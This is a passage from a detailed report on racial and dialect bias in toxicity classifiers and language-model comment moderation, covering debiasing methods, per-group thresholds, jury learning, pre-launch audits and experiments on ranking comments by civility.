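| Automatic relabelling (Zhou and colleagues) | 16.8% | 12.7% | F1 92.3 to 91.6 |
| Second classifier for AAE (Halevy and colleagues) | 22.9% | 18.3% | F1 unchanged at 89.6 |

In the last row's test, only 17 of the 117 AAE tweets counted as acceptable, so the improvement amounts to an average of less than one tweet per run over ten runs. Even with that improvement, the system flagged acceptable AAE tweets four times as often as acceptable SAE ones.

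Reducing the bias increased missed abuse much more when Halevy and colleagues trained the system to find hate speech alone. False flags on AAE fell from 3.5 to 0.8 percent, but the share of hateful AAE tweets that the system missed rose from 52 to 80 percent. Some tweets counted as missed abuse, however, were not abusive and had been mislabeled. When the researchers read 17 of the system's mistakes on tweets classed as AAE, they blamed six on the original annotators, who had labeled as toxic a joke about eating cottage cheese three times a day.

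*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) retested adversarial training with a newer language model and found an effect in only some of the models. Its notes on individual tweets suggest the same problem with labels, because many AAE tweets labelled abusive or hateful contained the n-word but didn't seem abusive.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found another hidden drawback. Surana trained classifiers on news comments that Jigsaw had released, giving more weight to rare combinations of identity and label. For comments mentioning white people, this raised the BPSN AUC, which measures how reliably a classifier scores acceptable comments that mention a group below toxic comments that don't, from 0.78 to 0.88. But the share of these acceptable comments that scored above 0.9 also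 rose, from 0.5 to 10.4 percent. The score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that sorts comments by score might benefit from this change, but one that blocks everything above 0.9 would block many more harmless comments.

### A different threshold for each group

A site can keep the same classifier and change the threshold for one group. If acceptable AAE comments score too high, the site can flag AAE comments only above, say, 0.7 instead of 0.55. If every AAE score is too high by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount cancels the error exactly.

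Setting a higher threshold for AAE works less well if only the acceptable comments score too high. Suppose toxic comments average 0.7 in both dialects, acceptable AAE comments average 0.4 and acceptable SAE comments 0.25, all with a standard deviation of 0.15. At a threshold of 0.55, the site flags 16 percent of acceptable AAE comments and 2 percent of acceptable SAE ones, and catches 84 percent of toxic comments in each dialect. Raising the AAE threshold to 0.7 cuts the false positive rate for AAE to 2 percent, but the site then catches only half of the toxic AAE comments, some of which insult other AAE speakers.

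In Surana's test with identity mentions, separate thresholds did little to reduce the bias. The classifier's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no identity, and a separate threshold reduced that difference to 19.7 points. For comments mentioning Muslims, the difference grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Most harmless comments already scored near zero, but a few scored as high as toxic ones, so no threshold could separate them. Each group had fewer than 300 comments, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results may differ for dialect, because toxic-bert's scores for AAE tweets were more spread out, but that needs a separate test.

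A threshold for AAE also requires the site to decide who is writing in AAE. The usual dialect model works poorly on short texts and predicts race badly, so many Black writers would still get the stricter threshold. Other people could get the lenient one by imitating the dialect. In Halevy and colleagues' system, three abusive tweets that the general classifier had caught went unflagged because the dialect model wrongly classed them as AAE. One was a tirade against Haitians, and another seems to mock Black speech while complaining about a "colored reverend".

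Treating people differently according to an inferred trait carries legal risk. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A site that estimates dialect as a stand-in for race would find it hard to argue that the estimate reveals nothing about race. In the United States, civil rights laws limit unequal treatment by race in many settings, even when the purpose is to help. How these laws would apply to the threshold in a comment section is unsettled.

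Even where the practice is legal, it creates a privacy risk, because a file of commenters' probable race could leak or the site could later use it for advertising. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to consider who is speaking and to whom, but they concede that this would mean holding more personal data about the people least able to cope with the harm if something goes wrong. A site can instead set a threshold for each forum or section, which is cruder but doesn't require guessing anyone's race.

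### Choosing a jury

All these methods assume there is a correct label to recover. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from the view that people will go on disagreeing and that someone has to choose whose judgement counts. Its system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A site then specifies the make-up of a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, with a quarter of the jury Black. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median verdict.

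Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings much better than an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everybody. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ordinary classifier's average error was 0.90 overall and 1.12 for Black annotators. With jury learning, the errors were 0.61 and 0.65. A version given only the annotators' demographic groups had an average error of 0.81 overall. Most of the gain therefore came from learning about individuals, which is a reason not to let one "Black view" stand for all Black annotators.

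The researchers asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. These had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the ordinary classifier's annotator pool, which was 74 percent white. The juries reversed about 14 percent of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about. The researchers don't report how many reversals favoured AAE writers. Six moderators expected their juries to call more comments toxic.

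A site could also vary the jury by subject. The researchers give the example of reserving six seats for Black jurors when a tweet contains the Black Lives Matter hashtag. That could help people who describe racism, without requiring a guess about the comment's author. But a site can also choose racist jurors, and the researchers warn that a company might blame the jury for the company's own decisions. The method also requires detailed records of annotators' identities and opinions, which moves the privacy problem from commenters to annotators.

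Chen and Lee (2026) suggest in *Whose Judgments Count?* that proportional representation among moderators would not be enough to protect Black users equally. They used ratings from 16,221 Americans to simulate moderation teams and measured how much each team reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. When teams matched the US population or the other real populations they tried, Black users got the least protection of any racial group, with a reduction of 10.6 to 13.5 percent in the toxicity they perceived. When a majority of five moderators decided, Black users remained less protected than white users until about 60 percent of the moderator pool was Black.

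The simulation covers abuse that moderators leave up, but not acceptable comments that they take down. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to want a given comment removed, so a site that adds Black annotators should be prepared for more flags overall.

### What a publisher can do without retraining

A publisher that uses a vendor's classifier can still change the single threshold that applies to everyone, but raising it does not reliably make the results fairer. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) reports that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective's results fairer but made those of another Google service less fair. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested fixes available to customers of a vendor's early-warning software in another field and found that tuning a single threshold did little to reduce bias.

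The publisher has more control over what happens to comments that score above the threshold. It can follow The New York Times's rule that only people reject comments, and use the score just to order the moderators' queue. A false flag then delays the comment, so the site also needs a time limit, after which it either has someone read the comment or publishes it.

Moderators need to read the highest-scoring comments as well as the doubtful ones. Surana simulated a system that sent moderators the 30 percent of comments the classifier was least confident about. The error rate on the rest fell from 5.4 to 0.75 percent, but it was still 11 points higher for comments mentioning white people than for those mentioning no identity. The classifier was confident about many of those mistakes, so if a site automatically rejected the highest-scoring comments, no moderator would see them.

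Human review also has limits, since moderators may share users' discomfort with disclosures of racism. Reworded guidelines may help here too, especially if they let people quote the racist insults they describe.

Appeals catch some of the remaining errors. Writers can appeal only if they know that the site held or demoted their comment, and someone other than the first moderator should review the appeal without relying on the classifier's score. For online platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, Article 20 already forbids deciding complaints by automated means alone. Publishers should count successful appeals by subject and keep the comments for future tests. A low number of appeals doesn't prove that moderation is fair, because people who expect to be ignored may not appeal.

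### A minimal audit

Before launch, a publisher can check a classifier with four tests. None of them requires access to the model itself.

| Test | Material | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Matched texts | The same messages in AAE and SAE | How often only one version crosses the threshold |
| Local sample | The site's own past comments, labelled by people | The classifier's flags and the labels |
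| Error rates by group | The same sample, divided by dialect and subject | False flags and missed abuse in each group |
| Top-of-page share | Past discussions, sorted again with the score | Each group's share of comments and of the top ten places |

AAE speakers should write or check the matched texts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a study of how language models continue text, kept only examples that annotators found natural, which is a useful precaution. It also found the strongest bias with multiple negatives such as "ain't nobody", so the set should include those. Most pairs should contain no swearing, and some should describe racism. Suppose that, out of 300 pairs, only the AAE version crosses the threshold in 18 and only the SAE version does in 4. If dialect made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 200 audits.

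Matched texts show whether dialect changes the score, but the publisher needs real comments to measure how often that happens on the site. For a master's thesis, *Language, Identity, and Bias*, Dees (2025) labelled a set of AAE tweets by hand to examine false positives. A publisher could do the same with its own archive, preferably asking consenting commenters how they speak and having several AAE speakers label the comments without seeing the scores. With 400 acceptable comments in each group and false positive rates of 10 and 5 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points, small enough to show that the 5-point gap is real. Halevy and colleagues' test had only 17 acceptable AAE tweets, which gives a margin of about 20 points on a single rate.

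*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, measured each group's results both at a fixed threshold and across all thresholds. A publisher that might later change its threshold should do the same. It should report missed abuse alongside false flags, because a classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. The publisher should also give separate results for comments that describe racism.

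For the last test, the publisher re-sorts a few hundred old discussions with and without the toxicity score and counts how many AAE comments reach the top ten in each. If AAE comments make up 20 percent of all comments and 19 percent of the top places without the score, but only 8 percent of the top places with it, the score caused the drop. The publisher should decide beforehand how large a drop would stop the launch, since almost any result can seem acceptable once the software is ready.

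The audit applies only to the version tested. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name ending in "latest", and that the model behind that name may change. A publisher that uses such a service should save its matched texts and rescore them every few weeks.

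## Do large language models do better?

Large language models do better in some ways. A site can tell a language model what the site's rules allow, for example that people may quote an insult when they report it, and Perspective had no setting for that. But some of the newer moderation services have made more mistakes than Perspective on news comments, and they often disagree with one another. There is little evidence on how they treat comments in AAE. Most published tests also used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

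### How a language model moderates

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A site that moderates with one sends it a prompt containing the site's rules, the comment and a request for a verdict. The prompt can also include the article, earlier comments in the thread or information about the commenter. The model returns a word such as "allow" or "remove", and a reason if requested. *HateXScore* (2026), a study of how good these reasons are, prompted seven models to classify texts as hateful or not and explain why.

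Suppose someone comments, "My manager be calling me out my name." In AAE, this means that the manager regularly insults the writer. If a site's operators disagree with a toxicity classifier's score for this sentence, they can only change the score threshold. With a language model, they can add to the prompt a rule that people may describe insults aimed at them, the parent comment, and an explanation of the idiom. They can do this in an afternoon without retraining the model.

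Sites can choose among three types of system.

| Type | Examples | Who sets the rules | What the site gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Claude, GPT-4o | The site, in its prompt | Whatever the prompt asks for |
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI's and Mistral's | The vendor | Scores and flags for fixed categories |
| Guard model | Llama Guard | The developer, in a list of categories that comes with the model | A flag, with the category |

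An endpoint is a ready-made service that a site calls much as it called Perspective. A site that replaces Perspective with an endpoint gets newer technology but still can't give the software its own rules. Guard models are language models with extra training for moderation. Llama Guard's developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, not reader comments. Anyone can download it, so a site can keep running the same version indefinitely.

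A site with its own labelled comments can also train a language model on them. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) trained four multilingual models on comments in English and Danish. The models separately label whether a comment is hateful, is constructive, and agrees with the comment it answers, so they can mark a comment as both hateful and constructive, which a single toxicity score can't do.

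### What context adds

The best evidence for language models on speech about racism is still a 2024 test by Gligorić and colleagues. In it, GPT-4 wrongly flagged less than half as many replies to hateful statements as Perspective's toxicity score did. GPT-4 did even better when longer instructions told it to reason in steps, but such instructions make each verdict slower and more expensive, so a busy site might leave them out.

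Newer models reason in steps by default. Thomas Davidson, a sociologist who also led one of the 2019 studies of AAE, compared three of them (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4) with 1,854 American adults in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025). The people and models looked at pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to violate a policy like Twitter's. The posts varied in the author's identity, the topic, engagement counts such as likes, and whether they contained swearing or a slur.

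The models wrote more reasoning about the pairs that people took longer to judge. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose, against a typical time of 11 seconds, and all three models also wrote much more. Gemini was the only one whose reasoning Davidson could read. When two posts were equally offensive, it usually wrote that both broke the policy and then compared other things, such as who the author was and what the discussion was about, which Perspective couldn't have done.

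This result is about effort, and two judges can find the same case difficult and still decide it differently. Davidson suggests that sites could send comments to a person when the model's reasoning is unusually long. That would help with comments the model finds hard, but a model might mistake a friendly slur for a hostile one with little reasoning, and the comment wouldn't be sent to a moderator. The written reasoning may not reveal the mistake either, because, as Davidson notes, it sometimes omits information that affected the decision.

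Information about the author can also make a model's verdict worse. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) took texts that four language models had judged for hate speech and added signs of the speaker's ethnicity, either by stating it or by using features of a dialect. Some verdicts flipped, and how often depended on the kind of sign, the size of the model and the ethnicity. A flip isn't always a mistake, since a slur can be hateful from one speaker and reclaimed by another. But the researchers concluded that the models were brittle and biased, and they advised caution in using them for moderation.

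Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that giving models a demographic persona, by telling them to judge as a member of a particular community, made them less confident without bringing their answers closer to people's. They had more success asking about separate attributes of a text and combining the answers statistically. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that changing the persona in the prompt changes models' verdicts on hate speech. A persona can therefore affect which comments a site removes even if it doesn't represent anyone's opinion.

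Larger models aren't reliably better on posts that readers disagree about. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2026) tested models of different sizes from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL families on social media posts. The largest tended to do best on posts that people agreed about, but medium-sized ones often did better on posts that divided people. Posts containing reclaimed slurs or arguments about racism are likely to divide people.

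### Ready-made services on news comments

*Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial services between March and August 2024, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Amazon's service used models based on BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, and most of the other vendors disclosed little about theirs. The results are therefore evidence about the commercial services available in 2024, and only partly about large language models.

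The table shows two of the four datasets. One contains comments from news sites, and the other contains social media posts chosen to include implied stereotypes, which can be hateful without any slur. Half the texts in each were hateful or toxic, a far larger share than on a real site.

| Service | News comments wrongly flagged | Toxic news comments missed | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Hateful posts missed |
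|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

On news comments, OpenAI's endpoint flagged five times as many acceptable comments as Perspective did and missed more toxic ones. The comparison favours Perspective, however, because the labels came from Jigsaw's own annotation project. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's agreement with such labels shows only that it learned Jigsaw's scheme. The researchers also kept only the news comments that all annotators had labelled the same way, which removed the disputed comments, presumably including many about race.

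No service was consistently best for texts about Black people. The researchers used AUC to measure how well each service ranked toxic texts above harmless ones in a sample where half the texts concerned a given group. When that group was Black people, Perspective had an AUC of 0.87 on news comments and OpenAI had 0.73. On a collection of short social media posts, OpenAI had 0.88 and Perspective had 0.77. A publisher can't tell from either result alone which service would suit its readers.

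To find out why the services made mistakes, two of the researchers read 928 texts that a service had wrongly flagged, none of them from the news comments. Ordinary statements that named a group were a common problem for every service, though less so for Perspective. Of OpenAI's mistakes, 7 percent involved a dialect, compared with 5 percent of Perspective's, and 10 percent involved reclaimed language, compared with none of Perspective's. Replacing Perspective with a newer service therefore doesn't eliminate the problem, though these figures are shares of each service's mistakes, not error rates, and so don't show that OpenAI treats AAE worse.

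### Comments that mention race

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) looked only at errors in which a service flagged acceptable text or scored it too high. They audited Perspective, Llama Guard, OpenAI's endpoint, a Google service, and Claude with a moderation prompt from Anthropic. They used about 544,000 online comments and similar short texts, plus about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plots of films and television episodes. They sorted the texts into nine identity groups according to whom each text was about.

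Their main measure, which they call speech suppression, is simple for services that return a yes or no:

speech suppression for a group = false positive rate for text about the group / false positive rate for all text

A value of 1 means that a service wrongly flags text about the group no more often than other text. Across both kinds of material, Perspective's highest value for any group was 1.58, for comments about LGBT people. Every other service reached at least 2.3 for some group. The researchers credit Perspective's better result to Jigsaw's long attention to the problem.

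The audit reports that Claude wrongly flagged about 60 percent of the acceptable short texts, and that it wrongly flagged text about white people at 1.97 times the overall rate. Together these figures imply a rate of about 118 percent, which is impossible, so either one of them is wrong or the researchers averaged them in different ways.

A second analysis in the audit doesn't depend on those ratios. It estimates how much each identity raises the odds that a service will wrongly flag a text, holding the other identities, the length and a few other features constant. The published coefficients convert into these odds ratios:

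| System | Text about non-white people | Text about white people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude with Anthropic's prompt | 1.2 | 1.8 |

All three systems were more likely to flag acceptable text if it mentioned race, whichever race it was. Perspective, by contrast, gave text about non-white people lower scores than otherwise similar text. The extra flags matter for disclosures of racism, which often name both the writer's race and the offender's. If the effects of the two mentions combine as the analysis assumes, a text that names both races would have about eight times the odds of being wrongly flagged by Llama Guard. Part of the effect could come from how heated comments that mention race often are, which the analysis doesn't measure.

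The researchers also read 50 mistakes by each system on the short texts. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's, 35 of Claude's and 26 of Llama Guard's, but in 6 of Perspective's. Perspective more often wrongly flagged crude language that insulted nobody. A news site that switched from Perspective to one of the other systems might therefore block less swearing and more political argument, which is why many readers comment.

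The audit includes Black people in its non-white group, with no separate category for them, and it doesn't record anyone's dialect. The services also date from around 2024. Anthropic's suggested prompt was general, and a publisher could write one that explicitly permits political argument.

### The same sentence in seven systems

If two systems classify the same comment differently, whether readers see it depends on which one the site uses. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured these differences using about 1.3 million artificial sentences. The 958,500 hateful sentences each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hateful phrases, with or without one of 70 calls to action. The rest were neutral or positive, such as "All [group] are great people."

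Four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the OpenAI and Mistral endpoints, and Perspective scored the sentences. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. The scores agreed most for sentences about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least for those about education, class and special interests. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score was 0.94 from Mistral's endpoint and 0.42 from OpenAI's.

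Scores from different systems aren't on the same scale, so these gaps exaggerate the practical disagreement. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's endpoint flags anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so a sentence scored 0.5 would be flagged as hateful by OpenAI's endpoint but not by Mistral's. The general models had no fixed cut-off. Claude and GPT-4o labeled sentences containing the worst anti-Black slur as hate speech almost regardless of the scores they gave them.

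The systems' disagreement is clearer in the positive sentences. When a sentence praised a group with a racial slur, Claude scored it between 0.86 and nearly 1, and OpenAI's endpoint scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. Neither system had information about the speaker. Claude's scores would suit an outsider sneering at the group and OpenAI's would suit a member of it, so each system would misjudge one of the speakers in a conversation between the two. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's endpoint averaged about 0.1. Most of the newer systems were thus less prone to raise a score because a sentence named a group.

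The study shows how much the systems differ without instructions on what to look for. The researchers deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see which definition each would apply by default. Part of the disagreement is about policy, since it is debatable whether an insult to "stupid people" is hate speech. A site's written rules could settle that. The test can't show how much disagreement would remain with such rules, or how the systems would handle real comments, which seldom follow a template.

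It also reveals a problem for ranking. The general models wrote their scores as numbers, as the prompt instructed. The spreads the study reports for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral Large are all whole ninths (0.333, 0.444 and 0.111), as a scale with ten values would produce. Such a scale is fine for deciding what to remove, but on a page with 300 comments it would leave dozens tied, and a site would need something else, such as recommendations, to order them.

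Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* quotes Fasching as saying that Facebook, Instagram and X don't disclose which models they use, but that it is "highly likely" they use or are considering these or similar ones. The problem isn't confined to the systems in this test. *xList-Hate* (2026), reviewing other research, reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same content and don't share one stable idea of hate speech.

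### Hidden prejudice against AAE speakers

A model can give fair answers to questions about Black people and still associate worse traits with someone who writes in AAE. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-4, texts in AAE and in SAE without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the models associated with each writer. The adjectives for AAE speakers were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in experiments with people. When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the adjectives were much more positive.

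The same models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Training models on human feedback, the usual way to make them behave acceptably, hid the prejudice without removing it. A publisher therefore can't rule out bias by asking a model for opinions about AAE or by checking how it treats comments that mention Black people.

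The study didn't ask the models to moderate comments. A model that associates AAE with bad character might also wrongly classify it as hostile, but that has to be tested. *Who Speaks Matters* comes closer to such a test. It found that adding features of a dialect could change whether a model classified text as hate speech. The four models it tested are from 2024 or earlier.

Later tests suggest that models still handle AAE less well, though these tests don't measure moderation either. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, six open models received the beginning of a text in AAE and were more likely to continue it in SAE. The researchers reduced this tendency by adjusting the models' internal calculations while they ran, which worked better than changing the prompt. If the same is true of moderation, explaining in the prompt that a comment is in AAE will be of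 limited help, and a site that rents a closed model can't adjust its internal calculations. Naming the dialect may even backfire, as it did in the 2026 test of models' judgements of character.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 as comment moderators. Those models may well understand AAE better, since they are far more capable. But that may not make them fairer to its speakers, because the larger models in Hofmann and colleagues' study understood AAE better and were more prejudiced against people who speak it. A publisher could test this directly with the matched texts in its own audit.

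### What models inherit from toxicity scores

Developers filter the text used to train language models, and some have used toxicity scores to do so. Of the papers Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used Perspective to remove toxic text before training. If the filter overestimates the toxicity of AAE, the model is trained on less of it.

Suppose 10 percent of a collection is in AAE, and the developer removes everything that the classifier trained on the Founta dataset would label abusive. In the 2019 study by Davidson and colleagues, that classifier labeled 17.8 percent of AAE writers' tweets and 8 percent of the others abusive. At those rates, the AAE share of the collection would fall only from 10 to about 9 percent. But the filter would remove mainly the sentences that look rude to outsiders, including harmless uses of "his ass" and friendly uses of the n-word. A model needs such examples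 to learn that these expressions can be harmless.

Two studies from 2021 found such damage in practice. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied several methods of making a model less toxic, including further training on text labelled non-toxic. The models became worse at predicting text in general, and more so for AAE than for white-aligned English. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models on text filtered with Perspective and found that these models performed worse on text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

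The models in both studies were tiny by current standards, and developers of commercial models now publish little about how they filter training data. A much larger training set may contain enough AAE even after filtering. It is therefore unclear how much of this problem remains.

Testing a language model with Perspective can hide the damage. Another 61 papers in the survey by Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to evaluate language models, for instance by scoring what they wrote. If a developer filters training data with Perspective and then tests the model with it, the model learns to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic, including some harmless AAE, and gets a better score for doing so. The test can't detect this bias because the same bias affects its scores.

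### Verdicts that change without notice

A language model's verdict on a comment can change when the vendor updates the model, someone at the site rewrites the prompt, or the software includes a different part of the thread. Perspective also changed without much notice, but only when Jigsaw retrained it.

Average error rates can hide these changes. If an old and a new version of a model each wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 acceptable comments, but only 25 of those comments are the same, the error rate stays at 5 percent even though the new version blocks 25 comments that the old one allowed. If most of those 25 are in AAE, the site has become less fair. A publisher would notice only by comparing the two versions' decisions comment by comment and group by group.

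For comments about racism, the gain from context is probably worth this trouble, because clear instructions can prevent many mistaken flags. The argument is weaker for AAE, where nobody has shown that a prompt fixes the problem, and weaker still for an endpoint that doesn't accept a site's rules. A publisher can get most of the benefit by using a general model only on comments that a cheaper filter would hold, and by letting the model release comments but not reject them. The publisher should store the prompt and model version with every decision, change only one of them at a time, and test the old and new setups on the same few hundred comments before switching.

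## Should comments be ranked by civility at all?

The evidence for pushing abuse down the page is stronger than the evidence for putting the politest comments at the top. When researchers hid toxic posts from users, the users' own posts became less toxic, but the experiments don't show that hiding abuse brings back people it had driven away. Critics also argue that politeness is the wrong test, because a comment can deny other people's rights courteously or defend those rights angrily. Sites could instead rank comments by qualities such as reasoning, or by approval from opposing groups. Nobody appears to have tested these alternatives for bias against AAE.

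### The case for pushing abuse down

Abuse can silence people by driving them away, just as removing their comments can. Black Americans are no more likely than white Americans to report online harassment, but they much more often say it was racial. *The State of Online Harassment* (Vogels, 2021) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,093 US adults. In that survey, 37 percent of Black adults and 40 percent of white adults had experienced harassment, defined as anything from name-calling to stalking. Among those harassed, 54 percent of Black adults and 17 percent of white adults thought their race or ethnicity was a reason for it. That is about 20 percent of all Black adults and 7 percent of all white adults. In an earlier survey, described in Pew Research Center's *1 in 4 black Americans have faced online harassment*, the figures were 25 and 3 percent.

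There is some evidence that abuse makes people withdraw. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) cites a study that linked toxic comments to reduced activity among Wikipedia's volunteer editors.

Civility also has a place in theories of deliberative democracy, which hold that collective decisions gain legitimacy from the public discussion behind them. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, quote James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, who want participants "willing to talk and listen with civility and respect". Fishkin and Luskin also want every view that a significant part of the population holds to get attention, but ranking comments by civility can work against that.

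Ranking is a mild way to enforce civility. An abusive comment at the bottom of the page can still be read, but newcomers deciding whether to join in see better comments first.

### Six weeks without toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the effects of hiding toxic posts. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid all posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify for about half of the participants. This removed about 7 percent of the posts and comments they would have seen in that browser and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73 percent.

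The extension did not change participants' own posts, but those also became less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter. This is the best evidence for civility ranking, because it suggests that showing people less abuse leads them to write less of it. Part of the drop may have occurred because they had fewer provocative posts to answer. The researchers measured the drop with toxicity scores, so some of it could reflect less swearing rather than less hostility.

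With toxic posts hidden, participants spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9 percent, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there. Time on YouTube fell by 0.6 minutes a day, and time on Twitter didn't change significantly. Participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on related sites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Platforms that make their money from advertising therefore have a reason to leave toxic posts up.

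These averages could hide a benefit for people targeted by abuse. The researchers planned to compare users with more and less toxic feeds, but didn't plan to compare users of different races, so the experiment can't show whether Black users took part more.

People who spend less time on a platform aren't necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. There were signs that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones. Profane posts made no such difference, and people found them more entertaining than similar posts without swearing. A ranker that lowers both hateful and profane posts may show readers fewer posts they dislike, but also fewer they enjoy.

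The low threshold would have penalized AAE. Detoxify scored "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76 in the test by Resende and colleagues, so an extension like this one would probably have hidden that sentence. The experiment measured effects on readers but didn't measure effects on the people whose posts were hidden.

A later experiment, which two of the same researchers helped run, found that hiding toxic posts harmed readers as well. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For six weeks, an extension hid posts that scored above 0.33 on Perspective. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect,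 so the disruption of the feed doesn't explain these results.

The researchers think the filter cut people off from what their friends were arguing about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. A news site's comment section is more like Reddit in this respect, so filtering may harm its readers less. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts and letting each user decide whether to view them.

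### An experiment about partisan hostility

An experiment on X produced more encouraging results, but it didn't test civility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; study published in *Science* in 2025) used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts that expressed at least four were moved down the feed.

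After a week, people whose feeds showed fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. In a parallel experiment, participants who saw more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American polarization. While using the reduced feed, people rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad out of 100, but a survey afterwards found no lasting change in emotions. The study had 1,256 participants and found no significant effect on how much they used X.

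The experiment described in Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* moved posts such as calls to jail the other party's supporters, which can be worded politely. Rudeness alone didn't move a post, so a crude insult aimed at a football referee would have stayed where it was. The experiment therefore supports ranking posts by what they advocate, but it doesn't show that ranking them by tone would have the same effect. It also measured feelings between political parties, not between racial groups.

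### Polite but uncivil

The distinction between tone and content goes back to an influential 2004 article by the communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi, *Democracy Online*, which examined 287 discussion threads in political newsgroups. Papacharissi classed name-calling, swearing, sarcasm and writing in all capitals as impolite, and counted a message as uncivil only if it threatened democracy, denied people their rights or stereotyped a social group. Most messages were civil by this definition. Papacharissi argued that heated disagreement can be good for democracy and that researchers who equate civility with good manners miss this.

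Take two comments, both invented:

- "The guard grabbed me and called me a monkey, and every damn person in that shop just watched. I'm sick of this town."
- "I wish everyone well, but some races are less able to govern themselves and should not have an equal vote."

The first comment is impolite but civil in Papacharissi's sense. The writer swears and blames the bystanders, but threatens nobody's rights and is demanding equal treatment. A site that ranked by politeness would place it below the second comment, which is courteous but uncivil.

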